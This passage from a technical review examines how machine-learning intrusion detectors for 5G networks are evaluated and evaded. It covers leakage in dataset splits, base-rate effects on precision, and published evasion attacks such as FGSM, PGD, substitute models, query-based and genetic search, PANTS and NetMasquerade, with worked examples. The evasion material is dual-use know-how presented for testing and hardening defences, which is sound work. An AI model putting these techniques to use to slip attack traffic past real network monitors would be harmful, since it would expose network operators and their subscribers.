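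Less obvious shortcuts can survive this cleaning. Samarakoon and colleagues computed their flow features with the program Argus and ranked them by how strongly they separate benign from malicious flows. Seq and Offset ranked highest. The Argus manual page, Debian's *RA(1)*, defines "seq" as Argus's own sequence number and "offset" as the record's byte position in a file. *Feature Attribution* instead describes Offset as a field in the packet header, which would make it a real property of the traffic.

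If the columns follow the manual, the two strongest features describe a flow's position in the recording. The team saved each session to its own files and ran each flood in one continuous ten-minute block, so a flow's position could reveal much about its label. This is an inference from the manual, not a published finding, but a tester can easily check it by retraining without the two columns. The flow's start time is worth testing the same way, because the attacks ran to a timetable and *Feature Attribution* lists start time among the meaningful features for this dataset.

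The third-ranked feature is the packet's time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one, and it is harder to judge. The attacking computers reached the base station through a separate modem, while the phones used their own radios, so the counter may partly identify the laboratory's equipment. It could also be a real sign of an attack tool. A tester would want results with and without this feature.

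The way researchers split the data can leak as much information as any feature. They usually shuffle all the flows and hold some back for testing, keeping the same share of attacks in each part. *Feature Attribution* and *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026) both split 5G-NIDD this way. The latter fits its preprocessing to the training part alone, which prevents one common leak. But a ten-minute flood from one tool produces thousands of nearly identical flows, and shuffling puts some in training and some in the test, so the model only has to recognise flows almost identical to those it was trained on.

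A sounder method keeps each recording session whole, trains on earlier sessions and tests on later ones, because a deployed detector always faces traffic recorded after its training data. This is difficult with the public 5G datasets. 5G-NIDD covers two days, and no kind of attack occurs on both, so splitting it by day measures how the detector handles unfamiliar kinds of attack. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how well the detector recognises later examples of familiar ones. Slow-rate denial of service is the only kind recorded in two separate sessions with different tools (Slowloris and Torshammer), so a tester can train on traffic from one tool and test on traffic from the other. The dataset also has separate files for the two base stations, but the same attacks hit both at overlapping times, so splitting by base station doesn't separate earlier traffic from later traffic.

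The PFCP set is even more restrictive, because its makers ran each of the four kinds of flood only once, on separate days. A supervised classifier therefore can't train on one day's deletion flood and be tested on another's. The best available test is to train it on three kinds of flood and see whether it detects the fourth. An anomaly detector can train on benign traffic from some days and be tested on benign traffic and attacks from others.

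### How many alerts are real

Even with a fair split between training and test data, results can misrepresent how a detector would perform in deployment, because test sets contain far too many attacks. *Critical Analysis of 5G Networks Traffic Intrusion using PCA, t-SNE and UMAP* (2023) reports that 60.7 per cent of the flows in 5G-NIDD are malicious, whereas the share on a working network would normally be tiny.

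If a network carries 1,000,000 flows in an hour and 100 are malicious, a detector with a recall of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent catches 99 of the malicious flows. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 benign flows, which gives analysts about 1,000 false alerts, or about one every 3.6 seconds. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is therefore 99 / (99 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent.

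In general, if π is the share of flows that are malicious, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

When attacks are rare, *F* matters far more than *R*. Raising recall to 1.00 in this example would add one true alert. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

The random forest that Samarakoon and colleagues trained on 5G-NIDD wrongly flagged 114 of 143,443 benign test flows (0.08 per cent). In their test data, where most flows were attacks, its precision was 99.95 per cent. In the hour described above, the same rates would produce about 800 false alerts and a precision of 11 per cent.

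These figures count flows, and a single flood attack consists of many flows. An analyst needs only one of the 99 true alerts to find the attack. Software can also merge alerts that share a target, although this helps less when the false alerts are scattered across thousands of unrelated phones. A tester should therefore report attacks caught and false incidents per hour as well as the per-flow figures.

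Accuracy, the share of all samples classified correctly, hides the problem. A detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99 per cent accurate in the example, slightly better than the one that caught 99 attacks. Where most samples are attacks, high accuracy can instead hide a high false-positive rate. *Feature Attribution* also reports results for a classifier trained on a set of 4G and 5G signalling attacks. The classifier reached 99.2 per cent accuracy but flagged 34 of the 186 benign test samples, a false-positive rate of 18 per cent.

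A test set of that size can't establish a low false-positive rate anyway. The PFCP test in the same paper had 411 benign flows, and the detector wrongly flagged two of them. Even if it had flagged none, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.7 per cent, by the usual rule that zero events in *n* trials leaves an upper limit of about 3/*n*. Showing that a detector stays below 0.01 per cent takes at least 30,000 benign flows, and more if they come from a few sessions and resemble one another.

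Overall recall can also hide poor detection of a rare attack. UDP floods make up 62 per cent of the malicious flows in 5G-NIDD, while ICMP floods, which consist of "ping" requests, make up only 0.16 per cent. A detector could miss every ICMP flood and still have a recall above 99.8 per cent. Samarakoon and colleagues give results for each kind of attack, and these vary more than the overall figures. When a decision tree classified flows by kind of attack, its overall accuracy was 99.2 per cent, but about one in ten of the flows it labelled as UDP scans was something else. The evasion tests that follow need separate results for each kind of attack because a tester normally disguises one kind at a time.

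### Radio measurements and flow records together

*Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (Fard, Komarov and Wunder, June 2026) applies many of these precautions in testing whether a detector that reads both radio measurements and flow records does better than one that reads either alone. It uses the Dublin dataset, which Abed Zadeh, Civciss and colleagues recorded on a physical Open RAN testbed (*Netslab-5GORAN-IDD*, 2025). The flow records come from the base station's centralised unit, and the radio measurements from its distributed unit, which is closer to the antenna.

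The data came from 42 experimental runs, ten of them benign. Fard and colleagues cut each run into ten-second windows and summarised the flows and radio measurements in each. A new window started every two seconds, so neighbouring windows share eight seconds of traffic. With an ordinary random split, 41 of the 42 runs would have had windows in both the training and test data. The team instead assigned each whole run to training, validation or testing, and repeated the experiment with ten different assignments.

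They trained seven types of model, from logistic regression to a transformer, separately on each source. They then combined the two outputs by either averaging the probabilities or training another small model on them. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, they used ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack window higher than a random benign one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

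Radio measurements did better than flow records for every model. ROC-AUC was 0.93 to 0.96 with radio measurements and 0.83 to 0.85 with flow records, and the difference was statistically significant in all seven cases. Combining the two sometimes raised ROC-AUC slightly, with logistic regression reaching 0.973.

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and the combination looked worse when one was applied. Fard and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1 per cent of benign training windows would cross it, and counted an attack run as detected if at least one of its windows crossed it.

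| Model | Flows only | Radio only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.848 | 0.961 | 0.846 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.624 | 0.932 | 0.689 |
| Random forest | 0.636 | 0.916 | 0.659 |
| Residual neural network | 0.436 | 0.830 | 0.748 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.633 | 0.746 | 0.771 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.714 | 1.000 | 0.755 |
| Transformer | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.771 |

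Averaging lowered the share of runs detected for five models and raised it only for the two that had done worst on radio alone. The drops probably occurred because the average can fall below the threshold when the radio model gives a window a fairly high attack score and the flow model gives it a lower one. With only ten splits, none of the differences between radio and the average was statistically significant, so the table is better evidence that combining brought no reliable gain than that it does harm.

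The detection rates also need careful interpretation because long attack runs are more likely to be detected by chance. Denial-of-service runs in the test data had between 4 and 838 attack windows, with a median of 40. If benign-looking windows crossed the threshold independently 1 per cent of the time, a 40-window run would be "detected" by chance in about a third of cases. Overlap between windows makes the real figure lower, but does not remove the advantage of longer runs. A single monitored site produces one window every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate gives about 18 false alerts an hour. Fard and colleagues could not measure false alarms per run, because each test set contained only one benign run.

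Combining the sources helped more clearly when the model had to name the type of traffic. Macro F1, which balances precision and recall within each class and then weights every class equally, rose by 4 to 11 points over radio alone for all seven models, although the best average was only 0.683. For that best model, XGBoost, the score for web attacks rose from 0.678 to 0.900, since these attacks show up in both the web requests and the use of the radio link. Scores for port scans and password guessing also improved. The score fell from 0.734 to 0.633 for distributed denial of service and from 0.532 to 0.505 for single-source denial of service, because the flow records added almost nothing but noise.

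The detectors' persistent weakness was denial of service. They classed 27 to 46 per cent of its windows as benign across every combination of model, data source and window length. Logistic regression and the transformer made this mistake about equally often, so a larger model would probably not fix it. Fard and colleagues suspect that the cause is summarising each window, which discards the order of events. In the summaries, an attack like Slowloris, which holds many connections open while sending almost nothing, looks like a quiet period. To measure how well slowing down a flood evades such a detector, a tester must first subtract the windows that it already misses.

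## How malicious traffic is altered to evade a detector

To evade a learned detector, an attacker starts with traffic that does the damage they want and searches for a version that does the same damage but scores below the alert threshold. Most published attacks do this search in feature space, where it is easier.

In the notation used earlier, *x* = F(*p*) is the list of features computed from packets *p*, and the detector raises an alert when the score D(*x*) exceeds τ. A feature-space attacker looks for a list of changes δ, one number per feature, such that

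D(*x* + δ) ≤ τ, with δ in Δ.

Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In most experiments, the attacker can raise or lower each feature by at most ε, the perturbation size.

Researchers often write the same problem in terms of the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a survey, use the form

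maximise ℓ(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all δ in Δ,

where ℓ is the loss, θ stands for the model's fitted parameters, and *y* is the correct label, here "malicious". Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. The attacker can't change θ, so they adjust *x* to make the loss large.

The limit ε comes from image recognition, where it is meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice. This makes little sense for traffic, which nobody looks at in that way. *PLAA* (2026), which proposes an attack on packets, argues that altered traffic must obey protocol rules and that its similarity to the original matters much less.

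### Attacks that use gradients

If the attacker has the model, they can calculate how its loss responds to a small change in each feature. The list of these responses is the gradient, written ∇ₓℓ. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses it once:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, *x*, *y*)).

Here *x*′ is the altered sample. The sign function keeps only the direction of each feature's effect on the loss, +1 or −1, so each feature that affects the loss moves by the full ε in the direction that raises it. Features with no effect do not change.

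A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, *x*ₖ, *y*))).

Here *x*ₖ is the sample after *k* steps, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any feature outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. PGD usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM but takes more computation.

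The following example, with invented numbers, shows what these methods do to a small linear detector. Suppose an attacker floods a server with UDP packets, and the server answers one packet in three. The detector reads three features and standardises each one by subtracting its average in normal traffic and dividing by its standard deviation.

| Feature | Normal average | Standard deviation | Flood | Standardised value | Weight |
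|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent per second | 100 | 100 | 300 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Average size of packets sent, bytes | 500 | 200 | 800 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Server's replies per second | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The score is the weighted sum, 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 3.1. This is above the threshold of 2.0, so the detector catches the flood.

All three weights are positive, so FGSM lowers every feature. With ε = 0.6, the score falls by 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 1.14, to 1.96, and the flood goes undetected. PGD with the same ε would end at the same point, because a linear detector has the same gradient everywhere. If the attacker can lower only the packet size by 0.6, the score falls to 2.74 and the detector still raises an alert.

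The full attack works because small changes add up across features. A detector that uses fifty features may therefore fail at a much smaller ε than one that uses three, provided the attacker can change all fifty.

### Attacks that need no gradients

An outsider rarely has the model, and some models have no useful gradient anyway. A decision tree's output stays flat and then jumps when a feature crosses a cut-off, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. (Attacks designed for trees come up with the defences against them.)

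An attacker can get round this with a transfer attack, which involves collecting or generating similar traffic, training a substitute model on it, altering malicious samples until they fool the substitute, and then using them against the real detector. This works when both models have learned similar boundaries between benign and malicious traffic, which the attacker can't check in advance. Results vary a lot between targets. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a review by Alatwi and Morisset (2021), describes a substitute-model attack on classifiers of traffic from the Tor anonymity network. The attack cut a neural network's accuracy from 96.3 to 2 per cent, but a support vector machine's only from 96.4 to 63.95 per cent.

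The attacker can also query the detector itself. If it returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. In the linear example, lowering the packet size by 0.1 changes the score from 3.10 to 3.04, so that feature's weight is 0.6. This takes one query per feature.

An attacker who can see only whether the detector raised an alert can still search for the smallest change that avoids one. In the example, moving every feature by 0.5 raises an alert and moving every feature by 1.0 doesn't, so the attacker tries 0.75 (no alert), 0.625 (no alert) and 0.5625 (alert). After these five queries, the attacker knows that the smallest sufficient change is between 0.5625 and 0.625 (the true value is about 0.58).

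Few real attackers would have unlimited access to a detector's answers, but *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) finds that many "black-box" attacks assume it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) acknowledges that its black-box attacker sees continuous scores and queries freely, which is more than a deployed detector usually allows. A tester should therefore report how many queries an attack used and what each returned, along with the evasion rate.

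Genetic search also queries the detector, but less systematically. The attacker starts with a population of altered samples, keeps those the detector scores lowest, combines their changes and adds small random mutations. After many rounds, the samples' scores tend to fall below the detection threshold. The method works on any detector and easily handles features that must be whole numbers or cannot take certain values, but it can need a great many queries. Manca and colleagues applied it to PFCP traffic in a test of a core detector.

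Sometimes random changes are enough to evade a detector, so the attacker doesn't need to search. Alatwi and Morisset describe an experiment in which Apruzzese and colleagues added random amounts to three features in the CTU-13 botnet data: duration, bytes exchanged and packets exchanged. Recall for three kinds of classifier fell from between 0.93 and 0.97 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Here too, the team changed features rather than packets.

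### Why changing the numbers can mislead

The successful attack on the linear detector required 240 packets a second, 680 bytes per packet, and 70 replies a second. No attacker can produce that combination against this server, because it answers one packet in three and would send 80 replies a second. At that rate, the reply-rate feature falls only to 0.6, the score is 2.04, and the detector raises an alert.

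The attack failed because its features depend on one another and the attacker controls only one side of the exchange. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports the same problem in its own experiments, where packet-length statistics and bytes per second depend partly on the victim's responses, which an attacker can influence only through the packets they send. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives a simpler example of dependence, in which the number of packets limits the possible ratio of bytes to packets. Altering one without the other gives a record that no real flow could produce, but none of the five attacks in that study enforces such rules.

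Protocols also rule out many values. If a feature records whether a flow uses TCP as 1 or 0, lowering it from 1 to 0.4 gives a value that no real flow can have. Changing it to 0 is valid, but the attacker would then have to carry out the attack over a different protocol, where it might not work.

Even valid changes may defeat the purpose of the attack. The original flood delivered 300 packets of 800 bytes, or 240,000 bytes, a second. The altered one would deliver 163,200 bytes, about a third less, and the server might cope with that. To maintain the original volume with 680-byte packets, the attacker would have to send about 353 a second, and the server would send more replies as well. The score would then rise to 3.36, making the flood easier to detect than before it was altered. By contrast, a scanner who waits longer between probes usually loses only time.

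Experiments often don't test whether altered traffic still works as an attack. Alatwi and Morisset describe a tool, Hydra, that altered packet rate, payload size and two-way traffic, and reduced one system's detection of a TCP connection flood from 100 per cent to zero. That result doesn't show whether the altered flood would still exhaust a server. The designers of IDSGAN, another evasion attack, said it left the features essential to each attack unchanged, but Alatwi and Morisset found that it had altered two of them.

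In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how often standard methods produce impossible records. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, a dataset of simulated traffic, and ran seven attacks on the dataset's malicious records. They then removed any altered record that did not have exactly one protocol, a 1 or 0 in each yes-or-no field, and a service and connection status that suited the protocol.

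For the worst method, 80.3 per cent of the altered records were invalid. Filtering out the invalid records reduced the measured harm to the classifier by 52 to 99.8 per cent for most attacks. FGSM and PGD did poorly because they change every feature at once, and neither produced any valid records against a convolutional network. A method that changes only a few influential features suited network data better.

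These figures support the view that feature-space results exaggerate the danger, but they don't show how much danger remains. The seven methods searched without applying the rules, and Grini and colleagues afterwards discarded the records that broke them. An attacker who searched only among valid records might do much better. The published filter is also lenient, since it checks categories and yes-or-no fields but not the arithmetic that connects numerical features. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* enforced eight such identities, but still warns that some altered flows may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

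*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that testing in feature space also measures robustness to attacks on packets, because every change to traffic eventually becomes a change to features. This is partly right, since if no feature change within the allowed set Δ can fool the detector, then no packet change whose effects stay inside Δ can fool it either.

Changes to packets can move a flow's features outside Δ. One extra packet can simultaneously change the flow's smallest gap between packets, its packet count and its average packet size, perhaps by far more than the ε in the experiment. An attacker who adds a few dummy packets could therefore evade a detector that passed a feature-space test at ε = 0.1. Feature-space tests are a quick way to find fragile features, but passing or failing one doesn't show what a real attacker could do.

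### Altering the packets themselves

A traffic-space attacker looks for a transformation *t* of the packets such that

D(F(*t*(*p*))) ≤ τ, with *t* in *T*,

where *T* contains only the changes this attacker could make, such as delaying their own packets, padding them or adding new ones.

The search is difficult because F, the function that turns packets into features, usually can't be reversed. Many packet sequences produce the same averages, and some lists of feature values match no possible packet sequence. Changing packets to alter one feature also alters others, which are called "side-effect features". *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) traces this term to Pierazzi and colleagues, who set out four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must keep its function, the change must survive any preprocessing, and the result must look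 plausible.

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, build such requirements into the search. Their software, PANTS, first uses a method such as PGD to find a promising change, then passes it to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas. The formulas describe how the features are computed, what the attacker can do and what must stay true of the flow. For example, no one can acknowledge a TCP packet before it has been sent, and a disguised voice call must still be usable. The solver looks for a packet sequence that satisfies the formulas and is close to the first-stage result. If there isn't one, PANTS drops some of the constraints from the first stage and tries again.

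In tests on three kinds of traffic classifier, PANTS found a valid disguise for a median of 35.31 per cent of samples, 70 per cent more often than Amoeba, an earlier method based on trial and error, and about twice as often as BAP, which uses gradients. The success rate was much higher in an example where a developer disguises an application's traffic as gaming to get a faster route, at 81.12 per cent against a simple neural network and 99.80 per cent against a transformer. Jin and Apostolaki presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

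PANTS is a tool for defenders, since it needs full access to the model. Its results concern traffic classification in general, so they are weak evidence of how often it would disguise a flood in a 5G core. They do show that altered traffic can still evade a classifier when it has to follow the rules of real traffic.

*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, an attack that needs much less information because it uses only the detector's verdicts. A model trained on benign traffic proposes realistic packet patterns, and a second model learns by trial and error which changes to make. The training penalises changes that weaken the attack or move it too far from the original. Across six detectors and 80 scenarios, NetMasquerade succeeded more than 96.65 per cent of the time on average, with no more than ten changes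 in any scenario. This is strong evidence that attackers can evade detection without gradients or scores, but they still need a way to obtain the verdicts.

Timing is often the easiest thing to alter. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes PANDA, an attack that reversibly encodes packets as an image. It applies FGSM only to the parts that represent gaps between packets, then converts the image back into valid traffic. Because an attacker can't change a packet already sent, the attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* predicts a live flow's features as it develops and chooses each change accordingly. It evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2 per cent of the time.

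A tester who adopts any of these methods has several things to check before counting an evasion:

- **Control.** Only packets that this attacker could send have changed. The replies come from a real server or a faithful simulation.
- **Validity.** The receiving software accepts the packets, and sessions open and close as they should.
- **Features.** The tester runs the altered capture through the same feature extractor that the deployed detector uses, and doesn't edit the output.
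- **Effect.** The attack still does its job. A flood still slows or stops the service, and a scan still finds the open ports.

Suppose 70 of 100 altered floods pass the detector, 50 of those consist of valid packets, and 20 of those 50 still overload the target. The evasion rate in feature space is 70 per cent, but only 20 of the floods endanger the operator. Reporting all three numbers lets a defender see whether the protection comes from the detector, from the protocol or from the alterations weakening the attack.

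### Evading IoT detectors with a substitute model

In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (March 2026) asked whether an outsider could evade a detector on a network of connected devices without querying it. They used the BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT datasets, both recorded on test networks at a university in Canberra. They split each dataset in half, giving one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. Both sides then trained nearest-neighbour, random forest, decision tree and XGBoost models.

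The attacker could directly alter three features: the flow's duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent. Five other features, such as packet rate, depend on these. The attacker could not alter the protocol, the ports, or the number of packets and bytes the victim sent back.

For each malicious flow, the attacker calculates how far each of three changeable features lies from its average in benign traffic and moves it part of the way towards that average. A projection then clips any value that falls outside its valid range. The attacker tries all seven combinations of the three features and, if none fools the substitute model, takes a larger step, up to ten times. Many flows passed as benign after the first step.

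The defenders' models had scored above 90 per cent on unaltered traffic. The table shows the share of altered attacks they still detected.

| Defender's model | Substitute: nearest neighbours | Substitute: random forest | Substitute: decision tree | Substitute: XGBoost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% | 47% | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Random forest | 56% | 49% | 53% | 52% | 53% |
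| Decision tree | 55% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| XGBoost | 69% | 53% | 69% | 63% | 64% |

The random forest was the attacker's best substitute model against all four defenders, so keeping the defender's choice of algorithm secret would have given little protection.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. XGBoost's detection of distributed denial of service fell from 100 to 14 per cent on BoT-IoT, but from 96 to 38 per cent on ToN-IoT. Detection of traffic from backdoors, here meaning malware that gives an intruder remote access, fell from over 90 to under 10 per cent for every model.

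Debicha and colleagues describe the changes as subtle. The average change in duration was between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds on ToN-IoT, and at most 1.17 seconds on BoT-IoT. Whether that is subtle depends on the flow's original duration. If a flow sends ten packets in a tenth of a second, its rate is 100 packets per second, and lengthening it by one second reduces the rate to about nine. This matters for the study's largest results, because the most common way of disguising denial-of-service traffic was to change only the duration.

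The attack is more constrained than plain FGSM, but the experiment altered recorded feature values, and Debicha and colleagues report no test that replays the altered packets against a target. Their attacker also had unusually good training data, since it received half of the same recordings. A real outsider would have to build a similar network and hope that its traffic resembled the victim's. The study is good evidence that substitute models can work without queries, but weaker evidence that the resulting floods would still do damage or that the method would work on an operator's own traffic.

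### Attacking TabNet, slice by slice

A preprint posted in August 2026, which has not been peer-reviewed, uses a transfer attack to test whether a detector with good overall accuracy protects every slice of a 5G network equally. The detector is TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that uses a mechanism called attention to select which features to rely on for each sample. TabNet classified 97.07 per cent of the test samples correctly.

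The data came from CICIoT2023, which contains no 5G slices, so the researchers assigned the traffic to slices by attack type. They put distributed denial of service in eMBB, the broadband slice. Single-source denial of service, interception and DNS spoofing went to URLLC, the low-latency slice. Botnet, scanning and injection attacks went to mMTC, the slice for simple devices.

One attack uses TabNet's attention weights to find the five most influential features and a substitute neural network to choose the direction in which to change them. At a perturbation size of 0.10, it changed an average of 3.9 of the 46 features and reduced accuracy by 50.2 percentage points, to 46.9 per cent. FGSM changed all 46 features and reduced accuracy by slightly less, 48.4 points.

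| Assigned slice | Test samples | Accuracy before | After the attention-guided attack | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eMBB | 5,815 | 99.7% | 48.6% | 60.1% |
| URLLC | 1,465 | 93.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| mMTC | 532 | 78.4% | 77.1% | 35.5% |

The preprint's main result is the near-total failure in URLLC, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. Under FGSM, a random forest and a simpler neural network each kept about half of their URLLC accuracy, so the failure is partly a weakness of TabNet. URLLC remained the most vulnerable slice when the researchers moved some borderline attack types between slices.

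The preprint's interpretation, that the detector would miss nearly all attacks on such a slice, doesn't follow from the figures. TabNet sorts traffic into 34 classes, and accuracy counts any wrong class as an error. If TabNet mistakes a single-source flood for a distributed one, an operator still gets an alert. The mapping makes this error look especially serious because it places the two kinds of flood in different slices. To measure evasion, the researchers would have to report how many altered attacks TabNet labelled benign.

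Accuracy under the attention-guided attack was 46.9 per cent at a perturbation size of 0.10 but 61.1 per cent at 0.50. A larger limit should not make a thorough attack less effective, because an attacker allowed to change a feature by 0.50 can still change it by only 0.10. The attack probably overshoots, in which case these tests did not measure TabNet's worst-case accuracy. The preprint also gives the accuracy on unaltered data as 93.7 per cent in one table and about 97 per cent elsewhere.

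All the changes were made in feature space. Three of the five chosen features record the use of SMTP, UDP or TCP, and an attacker can't make a UDP flood slightly more like TCP. The researchers acknowledge the general problem, noting that a changed count of connection requests would no longer match the other TCP counts, and they plan tests on an emulated 5G network. The preprint is a good reason to report results separately for each slice, but without those tests it isn't evidence that URLLC slices are unusually easy to attack.

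## Testing detectors of attacks on the 5G core

Most of the evasion results so far come from ordinary internet traffic or networks of connected devices. In *SAGE-5GC*, Manca and colleagues tested evasion on PFCP, the protocol the SMF uses to control the UPF. They published packet counts and results for each kind of attack, and several of the paper's main figures look less reassuring when checked against them.

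### Five attacks on PFCP

The packets come from 5G-Attacks, a public dataset of attacks on a 5G core. PFCP doesn't authenticate its messages, and all five kinds of attack exploit this by forging them.

| Kind of packet | What the forged messages do | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Swamp the receiver with session requests and "heartbeats", which normally check that the other end is working | 1,039 | 1,026 |
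| Deletion | End active sessions and so cut subscribers off | 7 | 13 |
| Modification | Change forwarding rules so that the UPF drops or misdirects traffic | 16 | 12 |
| Restoration-TEID | Corrupt the tunnel identifiers (TEIDs) that the UPF uses to recover sessions | 13 | 22 |
| PDN-0 fault | Set up sessions with contradictory settings that the UPF fails to check | 10 | 12 |
| Benign | | 4,731 | 4,732 |

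The training set contains another 21,341 benign packets and no attacks. Each sample is a single packet, so these detectors have to recognise a flood from the contents of one message, without the message rate that revealed the flood in the earlier toy example. This is possible here, probably because the attack tool filled several fields with random or unnecessary values.

### The guidelines

Manca and colleagues propose four guidelines for training a detector. The first is to remove addresses, ports and other details specific to one network, which the detector would use as shortcuts. The second is to keep only the protocol under study. They dropped all TCP and ICMP packets, and their preprocessing cut the IP, UDP and PFCP features from 70 to 33. The third is to turn every field into a number, fill in missing values, and test the detector with and without feature scaling. The fourth is to train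 on benign traffic alone and save the attacks for validation and testing.

Three more guidelines cover evaluation. Benign test traffic should come from sessions that the detector did not see in training, and attacks should be as rare as they are in a live network. Besides overall scores, testers should report false alarms and the results for each kind of attack. They should also test the detector against an attacker who adapts to it.

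These rules are sensible, but some are hard to follow. PFCP messages carry addresses in their own fields, so removing the addresses in the IP header isn't enough. Different PFCP messages also contain different fields. A deletion request has no forwarding rules, for example, and software that fills in a plausible value may make a forged request look more normal. Attacks make up 19 per cent of the test set, far more than a working core would carry.

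### How the attack searches for a disguise

The attack works on one malicious packet *p* at a time:

1. **Choose the fields.** The attacker picks a set of features, *J*, that they can change. Everything outside *J* stays fixed. Manca and colleagues chose *J* by hand from their knowledge of the protocol, but the paper doesn't list its members.
2. **Keep the packet possible.** A change is "feasible" if some real packet would produce the new feature values.
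3. **Keep the attack working.** The altered packet *p*′ must obey the protocol and do the same damage as *p*. The paper calls this compliance and writes it *p*′ ≡ *p*.
4. **Lower the score.** Among the packets that meet these conditions, the attacker looks for one that scores below the threshold τ.

In the notation used earlier, the attacker's task is to

minimise [D(F(*p*′)) − τ]₊ over *p*′ ≡ *p*, with F(*p*′)ᵢ = F(*p*)ᵢ for every feature *i* outside *J*.

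The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative value is replaced with zero. If τ is 4 and the original packet scores 6.5, the value starts at 2.5, which the attacker tries to reduce to zero. A modified version that scores 3.9 brings the value to zero, and the search stops.

Manca and colleagues tried two kinds of search. One, random search, replaces each field in *J* with a value drawn from earlier forged traffic. They allowed one such draw per packet, so this search represents an attacker who makes a single blind guess.

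The genetic search described earlier started here with the same kind of draws. It used a population of 20 and at most 100 queries per packet, or about five generations. The team ran two versions, differential evolution and an evolution strategy, which generate new candidates differently.

### Results with and without scaling

The experiment covered twelve base detectors and four ensembles. Each ensemble feeds the scores of five base detectors into a support vector classifier, which makes the final classification. The table shows each detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on unaltered traffic and its evasion rate under whichever genetic search did better. "Raw" means without feature scaling.

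| Detector | What gives a packet a high score | F1, raw | Evasion, raw | F1, scaled | Evasion, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | Values that are rare in each feature's histogram | 0.978 | 98.4% | 0.903 | 0% |
| COPOD | Extreme values, judged with a model of how features vary together | 0.534 | 0% | 0.549 | 0% |
| ECOD | Extreme values in individual features | 0.628 | 0% | 0.636 | 0% |
| Feature bagging | High scores from detectors that each read a random subset of features | 0.647 | 100% | 0.408 | 98.4% |
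| kNN | Distance from the nearest training packets | 0.695 | 100% | 0.695 | 0% |
| LOF | Sparser surroundings than its neighbours have | 0.560 | 100% | 0.523 | 100% |
| Isolation forest | Few random cuts needed to isolate it | 0.771 | 49.0% | 0.783 | 0.2% |
| LODA | Unusual position in simplified projections of the data | 0.103 | 100% | 0.359 | 100% |
| INNE | Isolation from its nearest neighbours | 0.694 | 100% | 0.695 | 100% |
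| PCA | Large reconstruction error | 0.495 | 0% | 0.496 | 0% |
| ABOD | Little variation in the angles to other packets | 0.695 | 100% | 0.694 | 0% |
| GMM | Low likelihood under a mixture of clusters | 0.419 | 0% | 0.589 | 0% |
| Ensemble with ABOD | HBOS, kNN, INNE, PCA and ABOD scores combined | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.988 | 98.4% |
| Ensemble with GMM | The same, with GMM replacing ABOD | 0.997 | 98.4% | 0.992 | 50.0% |
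| Ensemble with LOF | The same, with LOF replacing ABOD | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.992 | 50.0% |
| Ensemble with LOF and bagging | HBOS, kNN, INNE, LOF and feature bagging scores combined | 0.999 | 100% | 0.973 | 100% |

On raw features, the ensembles were almost perfect against unaltered attacks, so a tester who compared detectors only by F1 would have chosen one of them, even though they were almost useless against altered attacks.

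Scaling the features helped several detectors. The team subtracted each feature's median and divided by the spread of its middle values, so that a few extreme values had little influence. Scaling matters for detectors that measure distance because a tunnel identifier can run to many thousands, while a flag is either 0 or 1. Without scaling, the identifier dominates the distance, and an attacker who can change it controls most of the score. Scaling gives the flags more weight. Evasion of kNN and ABOD fell from 100 per cent to zero, but LOF, LODA and INNE still failed completely.

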